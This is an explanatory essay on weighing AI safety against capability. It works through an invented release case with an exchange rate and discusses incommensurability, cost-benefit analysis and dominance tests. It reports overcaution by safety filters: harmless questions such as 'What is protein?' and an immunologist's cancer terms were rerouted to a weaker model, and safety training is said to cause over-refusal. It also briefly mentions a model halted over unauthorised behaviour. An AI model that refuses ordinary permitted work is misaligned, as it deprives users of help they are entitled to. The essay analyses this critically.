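# How to settle disputes between AI safety and capability when no common measure exists

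## The dispute over AI safety and capability, and one worked case

A trade-off between safety and capability arises in artificial intelligence (AI) when a developer can make a system less likely to cause harm only by giving up or delaying some of the useful work it could do. Capability means how much useful work a system can do, on whatever scale a test uses, such as the share of programming problems it solves. Companies that train large AI models and the governments that regulate them both face such trade-offs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, described the dilemma from a developer's side: not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast is reckless.

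People disagree about how to balance AI safety against capability, often because they disagree about how dangerous a system is. But some would still disagree even if they agreed on the danger, because they differ on how much usefulness they would give up for a given reduction in it.

### Delayed releases, refused requests, paused training

The simplest trade-off is over when to release a finished model. Waiting gives the developer time to look for faults, but customers have to keep using an older model. A delay is worth only as much as what the developer learns or repairs during it. OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, saying that it had to balance capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

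With safeguards, the model is available but refuses some of the work people bring to it. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or put a classifier in front of it, a program that scores each request for danger and blocks those above a threshold. Dangerous and innocent requests often look alike, so a stricter threshold blocks more of both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Researchers call the mistaken rejection of such questions over-refusal, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that stronger safety training can cause it.

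Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the general public in April, so Anthropic added strict filters that send suspect requests to a weaker model. The question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger it, but IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes an immunologist who triggered it with standard cancer terminology. Both can be true, because the average over all users can be low even if biologists experience most of the interruptions.

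*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. If the requests that now get through are harmless, most of the original blocking added no safety. The remaining blocks are harder to remove. According to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, because an answer that helps a researcher develop a therapy could help someone else develop a biological weapon.

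A pause in training gives up a future model, or at least delays it. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its work on alignment (making a system behave as people intend). Amodei considers this a real sacrifice because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

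### Why better engineering does not remove the choice

One might hope that all this is a passing nuisance, and that a good enough technique would make a system both as safe and as capable as anyone could want. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues against that hope. He pictures a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other, and he finds at least four such dials that have little to do with how engineers built the system:

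- Testing before release finds faults. Up to a point it helps capability too, since the engineers learn how their system works. Past that point every further week of testing takes staff, money and computing power away from building.
- Human supervision catches mistakes, but it slows the system down and confines it to plans that people can understand.
- Internet access, money and extra computers let a system do more, and let it do more damage when something goes wrong. OpenAI turned this dial towards safety when it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 with internet access barred, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.
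- A system that stays well inside laws and customs will do less harm, and will also pass up some actions that would have been very good.

Four examples do not prove Byrnes's claim, and somebody may yet find a design that avoids the trade-off. In the case of testing, the trade-off would disappear if no available test could catch the remaining faults, since further testing would be pointless. But the developer would then have to decide whether to release the system at all, which is the same trade-off on a larger scale. The trade-off would also disappear if everyone, including the most cautious, were certain that the system was safe, which is conceivable but unlikely soon. Byrnes's claim therefore looks right for any system that people are now likely to build, though nobody has shown that it must hold for every possible one.

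Engineers can reduce the trade-off between safety and capability. Byrnes uses the term "alignment tax" for the extra resources or sacrifices that the safe version of a system requires over the unsafe one. The tax is zero if safety requires nothing extra and infinite if people know how to build only the unsafe version. Research on over-refusal lowers it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports experiments that split the refusals used in safety training into the statement of refusal and its explanation. Models trained on the explanations alone rejected fewer harmless requests, but with rare compromises in safety, so a small tax remains.

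People on either side have little reason to oppose such an improvement. They disagree about what to do once the available improvements are in place. Byrnes lists three things that might lead everyone to choose the safe setting: a low tax, people's own interest in keeping their systems under control, and a third item he deliberately leaves blank for governance specialists to fill with a legal or coordinating arrangement.

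### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about weights

Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, separate the empirical questions that AI raises from the normative ones. How likely a given harm is and how bad it would be are empirical questions. Their example of a normative question is how much risk to accept from applying AI to science if it could lengthen human lives but might also create dangerous new technologies. Evidence can settle empirical questions, at least in principle, but not normative ones.

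The disagreement over Anthropic's six-week delay is a clear example of a factual dispute. Amodei calls the delay substantial. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Better forecasting models, or waiting, could show who is closer to the truth.

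Suppose two people accept the same forecast, that a delay will keep a useful medical tool from patients for six weeks and lower the chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand. One wants the delay and the other does not, because they weigh patients' access to the tool and the risk of an accident differently. No experiment could show that either of them is mistaken.

Real arguments mix claims of fact with judgments about how much each consideration should weigh. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop to AI development because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. The size of the benefits is partly a forecast, but whether they justify the risk is a judgment about weight. Whether people can build AI safely is a question of fact, and Lifland disputes Amodei's answer.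 He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The two men may disagree less about weights than it seems. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, and Lifland would resume development, as slowly as he could, if China refused any deal. Good evidence about how long the safety research will take could therefore reduce their disagreement considerably.

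Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his belief in building AI safely without explaining it. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. This question is useful for analyzing such a dispute because it removes the worry that a rival would race ahead, leaving only the benefits and risks to weigh.

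Researchers can gather evidence of how people weigh safety against capability by asking how much risk they would accept for a given benefit, but this may not settle which weight to use. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes normative uncertainty, where there is something to learn about what counts as behaving well and a system can in principle learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where there is no prior standard or consensus to learn. A survey that found 60% of people holding one weight and 40% another would measure the disagreement accurately but leave open whose weight should govern. Facts can change people's weights, but two people can respond differently to the same facts. One might become more cautious after reading a hundred accident reports, while another could stay as bold as before without getting any fact wrong.

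### An invented case with four options

The following case and all its figures are invented. A developer has finished a new model and tested four options. A severe failure might be wiping a customer's records or breaking into a stranger's computer. The hard tasks are a fixed set of difficult professional jobs.

| Option | Severe failures per 10,000 test runs | Hard tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
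| Full release | 20 | 80% |
| Restricted release | 8 | 65% |
| Delay, keeping the older model | 2 | 50% |
| Weak restriction | 12 | 60% |

Full release opens the new model to everyone. Restricted release adds filters that prevent many failures but also block some useful work. Under Delay, customers keep the older model, so that row shows the older model's figures. Weak restriction uses cheaper filters that block more useful work and let more failures through than the filters in Restricted release.

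The obvious way to choose is to add the two columns, with failures counting against an option. But one failure and one percentage point of completed tasks are different things, and the sum needs an exchange rate between them. Call it w: the number of capability points (percentage points of hard tasks) that one avoided failure per 10,000 runs is worth. Then

score = tasks completed − w × failures.

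At three values of w the scores come out as follows.

| Option | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Restricted release | 57 | 49 | 41 |
| Delay | 48 | 46 | 44 |
| Weak restriction | 48 | 36 | 24 |

Each column has a different winner. The option with the highest score changes at values of w where two scores are equal. Full release and Restricted release tie when 80 − 20w = 65 − 8w, so 15 = 12w and w = 1.25. Restricted release and Delay tie when 65 − 8w = 50 − 2w, so 15 = 6w and w = 2.5. Full release therefore scores highest when w is below 1.25, Restricted release when w is between 1.25 and 2.5, and Delay when w is above 2.5. Weak restriction never scores highest because it is worse than Restricted release in both columns.

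Subtracting the failures as they stand is still a choice of w, because it sets w at 1. The result then depends on the unit the table uses for failures, even though the model is the same. If the table counts failures per 1,000 runs, Full release wins easily, with 78 points against 64.2 for Restricted release. If it counts them per 100,000 runs, Full release drops to −120 and Delay wins with 30.

Better evidence can still change which option someone should prefer. If the 20 failures under Full release came from a single batch of 10,000 runs, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 31 per 10,000. If further testing put it at 12, someone with w = 2 should switch from Restricted release to Full release, which would then score 56 against 49. Someone with w = 4 should still prefer Delay. More testing can shift the values of w at which the best option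 changes, but it cannot determine what w should be. In this case, the figures in the first table are taken as true and known to everyone, so that only the weights are in dispute.

A single constant w is also a simplification. Some people would give up a lot to avoid the first few failures and less to avoid the rest. Others would deny that the two columns have a common measure, a single scale that could express both.

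### Who decides, and by what right

Parties who cannot agree on w may still agree on how to choose. Whittlestone and Clarke report that some political scientists and philosophers respond to such disagreements by turning from the decision to the process behind it. Whittlestone and Clarke themselves expect less disagreement about procedures than about particular decisions, but they offer no evidence for this. One reason to doubt it is that anyone who can work out which option a procedure will select has a motive to argue for the procedure that selects the option they prefer.

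The parties to such a choice are its stakeholders, the people and groups whose interests it affects. These include customers and developers, and Dobbe and colleagues also count people whom an AI system affects only indirectly. In the invented case, the stranger whose computer the model might break into is therefore a stakeholder, as is the customer who wants the hard tasks done. An arbiter is a person or body appointed to decide a dispute for the parties.

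Several procedures could produce a decision without a shared exchange rate:

- Elimination rules strike out options that are clearly worse than another, such as Weak restriction, and leave the rest unranked.
- Voting combines the stakeholders' separate preferences into one choice.
- Bargaining lets the parties trade concessions until they reach a deal, sometimes with a veto for each of them or a lottery to break a deadlock.
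- A citizens' assembly gathers randomly selected members of the public to hear evidence, deliberate and recommend an option.
- Appointing an arbiter hands the judgement to someone else.
- A duty to give written reasons makes whoever decides set out the grounds, so that others can check and contest them.

Any of these can yield an answer that the losers refuse to accept, and the argument is then about legitimacy. Moral legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to decide for others, while perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the decision-maker has that right. People might believe that a company with a good name has the right when it doesn't, or fail to recognize the right of a scrupulously fair panel because few of them have heard of it. Surveys and experiments can measure perceived legitimacy, but they can't settle the moral question of whether the right exists.

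Whittlestone and Clarke rely on both senses of legitimacy. They want decisions about AI that everyone will view as legitimate, which is about what people believe. They also write that society has no legitimate procedures for deciding how to develop and use AI, because technology companies make many of the important decisions out of sight of the public and even governments. This objection is about who has the right to decide, and it would hold even if the public were content.

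## What it means for two values to have no common measure

People who set the exchange rate w at 1 and people who set it at 3 agree that some rate is right. Others think no rate is right because safety and capability are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure.

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who found that no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Aristotle applied the idea to values, suggesting that some are too different to measure in one unit, such as money. The common measure Chang has in mind is a cardinal scale, which has units, like the scale on a thermometer or a yardstick. The claim that the safety gained from a filter is one and a half times the usefulness lost has meaning only if such a scale exists.

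The first table of the invented case already depends on choices about what to count together. Its failure column counts a wiped customer record and a break-in at a stranger's computer as one failure each, and its task column gives every job the same weight. Whoever designed the test chose to count the two harms equally, without any finding that they are equally bad.

### Incommensurable values, comparable options

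Values can be incommensurable even when the options that contain them are easy to rank. For example, Restricted release beats Weak restriction in both columns, so we can rank them without w. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good, though some philosophers call such options "incommensurable" too.

People can often rank two options even when each is better in one column. Suppose a fifth option completed 81% of the hard tasks with 5,000 severe failures per 10,000 runs. It would score one percentage point higher than Full release on capability, but hardly anyone would hesitate to call it worse. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang gives the example that a lifetime achievement adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie does, though no unit measures both. People can rank things, or judge roughly how much better one is, without units. So the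 lack of a common measure does not by itself make a decision about AI difficult. The decision is difficult when the options differ a lot in kind and neither is clearly better overall, as with Full release and Restricted release.

Chang insists that nothing is simply better than anything else, only better in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. Two paintings might be incomparable in beauty but easy to compare in market value. Suppose a sales manager says that Full release is better for customers' productivity, and a security engineer says that it is worse for strangers' safety. They don't contradict each other unless both are talking about what the developer ought to release, all things considered.

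Someone who says that no amount of useful work could make up for a single severe failure is describing what philosophers call trumping. That person ranks all four options, with Delay first and Full release last, and so is not claiming incomparability either. Chang suspects that many apparent cases of incomparability are cases of trumping. People who refuse to compare friendship with money usually mean that friendship is worth more, but if the two were incomparable, neither would be worth more than the other.

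### The small-improvement argument

People who say that neither of two options is better may mean only that the options are tied, so an argument for incomparability has to rule out a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a way to do this, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz illustrated with a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The argument applies to the invented case as follows.

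1. Neither Full release (80% of tasks, 20 failures) nor Restricted release (65%, 8 failures) is better than the other.
2. Engineers then adjust the filters so that Restricted release completes 66% of tasks, still with 8 failures. The adjusted version is better than the original.
3. The adjusted version is still not better than Full release.
4. If Full release and the original Restricted release were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The adjusted version would then be better than Full release, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.
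5. Full release is therefore neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the original Restricted release.

A person who finds steps 1 and 3 both plausible doesn't have a single, precise exchange rate w, even privately. The original pair tie only at w = 1.25, so step 1 is false at any other rate. At 1.25 both score 55, and the extra point lifts the adjusted version to 56, which beats Full release, so step 3 is false.

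These judgements might be unreliable, because one percentage point is small and people might fail to register it. In *Hard Choices* Chang recommends enlarging the improvement until it definitely counts, so the engineers could aim for 68% instead. But at 80% Restricted release would match Full release on tasks, with 12 fewer failures, and would clearly be better. The judgement therefore has to change somewhere before 80%, and most people would struggle to say where. Chang also cites experimental work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make the combination of judgements the argument needs, though this is evidence about how people think, and they could still be wrong.

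### Does a procedure find the answer or make it?

Philosophers disagree about how to explain these judgements, and the disagreement matters when choosing a procedure. If a right answer already exists, a good procedure finds it. Otherwise, the answer is whatever the procedure produces, and the losers can ask what right anyone had to impose it.

Perhaps one option is better and nobody knows which. Everyone in the invented case knows the figures, so the ignorance would have to be about their value, with a correct w, say 1.9, that nobody has found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names several defenders of complete comparability. Some of them argue from language that, as a matter of logic, one of any two things is at least as good as the other. On this view, people use a procedure to discover the answer and should judge it by its accuracy, as they would judge a medical test.

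Chang replies that someone tasting lemon sorbet and apple pie can judge that neither tastes better to her, and that adding whipped cream to the pie does not change this. The taster can hardly be ignorant of how they taste to her. But nobody has that kind of authority over what is best for a model's customers and for strangers, so the reply does not carry over well to a release decision. Chang also argues that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better, but she grants that higher stakes demand more confidence, and the stakes of a release decision may be very high. Ignorance could therefore still explain disputes about AI. This explanation has a practical weakness, because unless someone can say how to find the correct w, nobody can check whether an expert panel or a vote comes closer to it.

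Raz accepted the argument's conclusion and took it to show that the options are incomparable. He thought it could still be rational to choose either one, provided there are good reasons for each and neither is worse. A procedure that selected either Full release or Restricted release would then be creating an answer. Chang objects that if no comparison holds at all, nothing can justify taking one option rather than the other, and the chooser merely "plumps" for it. Raz requires only that a justified choice be no worse than its rivals, while Chang also requires some positive fact about how the options compare.

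Chang thinks options are usually comparable. She calls two options "on a par" when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Unlike equal options, options on a par differ in value by a real amount, but the difference favours neither. Chang expects this when options are very different in kind but roughly similar in overall value.

Chang uses a chain to show that such options are comparable. It starts with a version of Restricted release that completes almost none of the tasks and still fails 8 times in 10,000. If everyone agrees that this version is worse than Full release, the two are comparable. The share of tasks completed then rises one percentage point at a time until it reaches 65%. Chang finds it incredible that a single point could turn comparable options into incomparable ones, so she concludes that the version at 65% is also comparable with Full release. Critics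 compare this with plucking hairs from a man's head one at a time, where no single hair seems to make him bald, yet he ends up bald. It is fair to suspect the same problem here, since many single points might together make the options incomparable even if no one point seems to.

If the options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can create a reason to prefer one by committing to it. Someone choosing between law and philosophy can commit to the security of a legal career, which gives her a reason to become a lawyer that she lacked before. It is less clear how this works for a dispute, because Chang describes commitment as an act of will that a person performs alone and that nobody else needs to recognize. A developer's commitment to wide access might give the developer a new reason to choose Full release, but it is hard to see how it gives one to the stranger whose computer the model breaks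 into. Stakeholders who want to commit as a group would first need a procedure for doing so.

John Broome (2022), in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, argues that the puzzle comes from the vagueness of comparative words like "better". "Bald" has borderline cases that no count of hairs would settle, and "better than" may have them too. Full release and Restricted release would be such a case, because it would be neither true nor false that one is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, makes the related criticism that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Broome offers two arguments for his view and calls neither conclusive. An earlier argument of his relied on a principle about comparatives, but other philosophers have since found many counterexamples to it.

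If Broome is right, a procedure draws a line that the meanings of our words don't fix, as a legislature does when it sets the age of adulthood at 18. The line is partly arbitrary, but drawing it settles the question. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, denies that hard choices can be settled this way. A teacher who declares that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's has not settled which is more beautiful. Likewise, a company could announce that Restricted release is better, and people could still sensibly argue about it. Defenders of vagueness answer that people keep arguing because the stakes are high or because others would have drawn the line elsewhere. Chang chose finger paintings to exclude high stakes, and her example has some force, but it persuades only those who already share her sense that the question stays open.

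For procedures, it probably matters less which of Raz, Chang and Broome is right than whether all three are wrong and a ranking exists but is unknown. On all three views, there is no definite winner between Full release and Restricted release for a committee to discover. A committee could still err, since selecting Weak restriction would be a mistake on any of these views.

### The objection that every choice implies a price

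A practical critic can say that none of this matters, because the developer has to choose something and the choice implies a range for w. Restricted release scores highest only when w is between 1.25 and 2.5, so a developer that chooses it has acted as though w lay in that range, even if it sincerely says that safety can't be weighed against capability. The critic concludes that developers use a common measure whether they admit it or not, and that they would do better to state it openly.

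Cost-benefit analysts state the exchange rate between values by expressing each gain and loss in money, and they favour the option with the largest net benefit. For risks of death they use the value of a statistical life, which is a rate for small changes in risk, not the price of a person. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. A regulator can then compare the cost of a safety rule with the value of the reduction in risk it should bring. An analyst could estimate w in much the same way, by asking customers how much useful work they would give up for one fewer failure.

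A developer that doesn't state how much capability it would give up to avoid a failure can also make wasteful decisions. For example, it might give up 10 points of capability in one product to avoid 2 failures, but refuse to give up 4 points in another to avoid 4 failures. If points and failures count alike in both products, the opposite decisions would have avoided twice as many failures and lost less than half as much capability. Applying one exchange rate to both decisions would have prevented this mistake.

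One reply is that an implied weight records a choice but doesn't justify it. If the developer had picked Restricted release by tossing a coin, the same arithmetic would have put w between 1.25 and 2.5, even though no one had weighed safety against capability. Citing the weight to defend the choice would be circular, since the weight was derived from the choice.

Another reply is that different decisions imply different exchange rates. The developer in the example gave up 5 points per avoided failure in one product and refused to give up 1 in the other. If a single common measure had guided both decisions, the rates would agree. The critic can answer that this conflict is the mistake, and that the developer should pick one rate and keep to it. Always using w = 1 would avoid the waste, but so would always using w = 3. Consistency therefore gives an organisation a reason to adopt some rate,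 but doesn't determine which one.

A survey of what people would pay doesn't fill this gap either. The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about risks to themselves. In the invented case, the customer gets the completed tasks but a stranger may suffer the break-in, so we can't infer much from the customer's willingness to accept failures about what the stranger should have to accept.

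Chang argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot measure value accurately if some values share no unit with the rest. She also mentions a compromise, which Aristotle hinted at: a stipulated currency can be good enough for practical purposes even though values are incommensurable. That seems the most defensible use of an exchange rate for AI. Calculation can't determine what w should be, but it can keep later decisions consistent once people have agreed on w or someone with the authority to do so has set it.

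### What writers on AI have made of it

Allan McCay, in a post about his article *Apples and oranges* (2025), argues that incommensurability may limit what AI can do. It could slow the automation of legal work, where people weigh justice against efficiency, and it could leave a system that excels elsewhere only "super-ish" because it cannot rationally resolve such conflicts. He also expects it to make alignment harder, and suggests that developers build models that recognise these choices and test them with a sort of Turing test. McCay moves quickly from the claim that values lack a single metric to the claim that a system cannot compare outcomes, but given Chang's distinction, the second does not follow from the first. His claim about superintelligence also assumes that these conflicts have a rational resolution that the system fails to find. If Raz is right that reason permits either option,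 a machine that picks one has done no worse than a wise human could.

Kangyu Wang (2025) claims in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise a hard choice. Many combine their objectives into one score using fixed weights, as the formula with w does. Such an agent always finds a winner or a tie. Others list every option that no other option beats on all counts. In the invented case, that list would contain Full release, Restricted release and Delay, but also the absurd fifth option with 5,000 failures, because nothing else completes 81% of the tasks. The agent cannot tell from the list which choices are hard, which are ties and which are obvious. Wang treats large language models separately because they can say that a choice is hard, but he doubts that they are really choosing when they advise someone.

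Wang's proposed remedy is an agent with several scoring models that use slightly different weights and must agree before it acts. With one model at w = 1 and another at w = 2, the first scores Full release 3 points higher, while the second scores Restricted release higher. The agent would report a hard choice, and an extra point for Restricted release would not change that. Wang presents this as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it. The result would also depend on which weights the engineers included. Models at 1.5 and 2 would both score Restricted release higher, so the agent would not report a hard choice. Even an agent that recognised a hard choice would, Wang thinks, lack the autonomy to resolve it as people sometimes do, by deliberating until they form a preference. A machine would have to change its own objectives to do this, and it is far from obvious that this would be desirable.

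Dobbe and colleagues borrow Chang's notions of parity and hard choices but apply them to many stakeholders at once. They think developers and stakeholders have to deliberate before they can put the options on one technical scale, so any common measure is a product of that deliberation. They call this process political because stakeholders differ in their interests and power. They want developers to treat dissent as a sign that a system's specification needs to change.

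Extending the idea to groups is useful, but it can blur the difference between disagreement and parity. Three stakeholders who set w at 1, 2 and 3 would choose Full release, Restricted release and Delay respectively. They have a serious dispute, but none of them faces a hard choice in Chang's sense. Wang imagines ethics experts who agree about everything, including that no single set of weights is correct. These experts face a hard choice even though they have no dispute. The stakeholders could vote on their options, but a vote would help the experts little, since none of them has a preference among the options.

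## Ruling out options without ranking the rest

People can often agree that some options should be ruled out even if they disagree on the exchange rate between safety and capability, or deny that one exists. Decision theorists have developed tests for discarding options without ranking all of them. Those who vote, bargain or judge then have fewer options to consider.

### Three tests

Dominance is the least controversial test. An option is dominated if another is better on at least one dimension and worse on none. Restricted release dominates Weak restriction, so anyone who wants more work done and fewer failures has to discard Weak restriction, whatever they think of w.

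Researchers have also applied dominance to real policies. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel before doctors offer it to a patient. They simulated hundreds of rules and recorded the deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access under each. They identified the dominated rules and left the choice among the others to policymakers.

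Dominance often rules out very few options. Even the absurd fifth option, with 81% of tasks and 5,000 failures, survives it. To discard that option, people don't need an exact value for w, but they do need an admissible range, meaning the set of exchange rates that no party can reject as unreasonable. Suppose that in the invented case the range runs from 1 to 2. The fifth option beats Full release only if w is below about 0.0002, so the range rules it out.

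This second test is called supervaluation, and it comes from the study of vague words. A man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line between bald and not bald, so we can call him bald without drawing it. In the same way, one option is better than another if it scores higher at every admissible rate. Restricted release scores higher than Delay at every rate from w = 1 to w = 2, so we can rule out Delay. Full release scores higher than Restricted release at w = 1 but lower at w = 2, so both remain.

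In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Full release and Restricted release are both maximal, but neither is optimal. Sen thinks a maximal option is good enough for a reasoned choice, so someone may choose either one even though the list has no winner. As Gray explains in *Optimization and Maximization*, maximal options don't require a complete ranking. A finite list always has at least one, provided its options don't form a cycle in which each is better than the next.

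Sen imagines a man who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh or the murder of a thousand people, but not both. Even the most careful reasoning may not let him rank the two. Sen calls this kind of incompleteness "assertive", as opposed to the "tentative" kind that more information or thought could remove. A decision may be due in either case, and Sen notes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) that people may have to choose before they have finished judging.

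Sen compares the person who insists on finding the best option to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. Similarly, while the developer in the invented case hesitates between Full release and Restricted release, customers keep using the older model. This is the same outcome as choosing Delay, which is worse than Restricted release at every admissible rate.

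### A compromise that never comes first

Maximality and supervaluation can disagree about a compromise. Suppose the engineers add a Middle setting that completes 72% of tasks with 14 failures. It beats Restricted release by 58 to 57 when w is 1, and Full release by 44 to 40 when w is 2. No single option beats it across the whole range, so it is maximal. But it never has the highest score, because Full release beats it whenever w is below about 1.33 and Restricted release beats it whenever w is above about 1.17.

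In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, Anders Herlitz combines the two tests. An option survives only if no other option is better than it and it is best, or tied for best, on at least one admissible way of making the standard precise. Middle would fail this combined test. This seems right if one of the rates between 1 and 2 is correct and nobody knows which, because Middle is then certainly not the best option. It is less convincing if, as Raz would say, no rate is correct. Middle might also be the only setting both sides would tolerate, and the developer would have ruled it out before they could say so.

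### Utility theory without a complete ranking

Economists usually represent a rational person's preferences with a single utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this from a few axioms, including completeness, which requires the person to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. Someone who cannot rank Full release and Restricted release, and is not indifferent between them, violates completeness.

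In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that, without completeness, one utility function can still give the higher number to whichever gamble a person prefers. But it also gives different numbers to gambles the person cannot rank, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the person prefers one gamble to another.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solved this by using a set of utility functions, U. For any two gambles p and q,

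p is at least as good as q if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in U.

If the functions in U disagree about p and q, the person does not rank them. Supervaluation over exchange rates has the same structure. Each rate w gives one function, which is the score used in the invented case, and U contains the functions for all rates from 1 to 2. Restricted release scores higher than Delay at every rate in this range. Its lead is 15 − 6w points, which falls from 9 at a rate of 1 to 3 at a rate of 2.

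Because the lead changes linearly with w, checking w = 1 and w = 2 is enough. A set with only those two functions ranks every pair of options exactly as the full set does. Dubra and colleagues therefore prove that the set is unique only in a qualified sense.

Their result requires the other standard axioms. One of them, continuity, rules out trumping, so no set of this kind represents the preferences of someone who thinks no amount of useful work could make up for a single severe failure.

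U can also contain one function for each stakeholder. Discarding Delay then means that every stakeholder scores Restricted release higher than Delay. Sen relies on this kind of partial agreement in his work on justice. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to end slavery, and they did not first have to agree on an ideal society. Sen supposes that Smith would have given markets a larger place in it than Wollstonecraft would.

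### Who sets the admissible range?

The mathematics doesn't determine which rates belong in the range, and the range decides which options survive:

| Admissible values of w | Options left |
|---|---|
| Any value from 0 up | Full release, Restricted release, Delay |
| 1 to 3 | Full release, Restricted release, Delay |
| 1 to 2 | Full release, Restricted release |
| 1.5 to 3 | Restricted release, Delay |
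| 1.5 to 2 | Restricted release |

A stakeholder who sets w at 3 prefers Delay. If the allowed range for w stops at 2, that preference is excluded before anyone votes. Whoever set the range had to judge a rate of 3 unreasonable, and nothing in the test results supports that judgement, even though the exclusion looks like a technicality.

Including every rate that anyone names would avoid excluding people, but it would reward exaggeration, because a wider range can only save options from elimination. Someone who wants to keep Delay on the list could claim a rate of 5, and someone who wants to keep Full release could claim 0.1. If enough people did this, the range would become so wide that only dominated options would be eliminated.

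The parties may not need to agree on the exact range, though. Full release stays on the list only if the range includes a rate of 1.25 or below, and Delay only if it includes one of 2.5 or above. Whether the range ends at 1.8 or 2.4 doesn't change the list, so the parties can argue only about whether the range meets those two conditions.

Moral philosophy might help set the lower end. De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, use the principle, accepted by many philosophers, that the reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason to provide a benefit of the same size. If one failure did as much harm as one percentage point of completed tasks did good, w would have to be above 1. But establishing that the two are the same size takes a common measure of harm and benefit, so the argument will not persuade people who deny that safety and capability have one.

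### Tie-breakers that depend on the menu

Once only Full release and Restricted release remain, we could choose between them on some further ground, such as cost. Philosophers call this a two-step model, and Herlitz (2019) shows in *Nondeterminacy, two-step models and justified choice* that it can go wrong.

Suppose the developer still has an earlier version of its filters, an option we'll call Old filters. It completes 64% of tasks with 9 failures, so Restricted release dominates it. But Old filters is the cheapest option to run, because its small classifier stops many requests before they reach the expensive model. The new filters use a large classifier that adds to the cost of every request.

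| Option | Failures | Tasks completed | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 20 | 80% | 10 cents |
| Restricted release | 8 | 65% | 12 cents |
| Old filters | 9 | 64% | 8 cents |

With all three options available, the developer first discards Old filters because Restricted release dominates it, then picks Full release because it is cheaper than Restricted release. If Restricted release is not available, the developer discards neither of the other two in the first step, because Old filters is better than Full release when w is 2 and worse when w is 1. The developer then picks Old filters because it is cheaper.

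Removing an option that the developer was not going to choose has changed its choice from Full release to Old filters. This violates basic contraction consistency, which requires that a permissible option stay permissible when other options are removed from the list.

One could defend the developer by arguing that there is a good reason not to use Old filters only while Restricted release is available. This may be an adequate defence for one person choosing alone, but it is weaker in a dispute, because someone who wants Full release could get it by adding Restricted release to the list with no intention of using it.

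Applying cost to each pair separately is worse, because every option then loses to another and none is maximal. Restricted release beats Old filters on tasks and failures, Old filters beats Full release on cost, and Full release beats Restricted release on cost. Herlitz (2020), in *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice*, argues that cycles like this can leave a chooser with no permissible option.

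Herlitz's repair is to restrict tie-breakers to admissible ways of making the original standard more precise, which in the invented case means rates between 1 and 2. At a rate of w = 1.6, Restricted release scores 52.2, Old filters 49.6 and Full release 48. An option's score doesn't depend on which other options are on the list, so removing one cannot reverse the order of the others.

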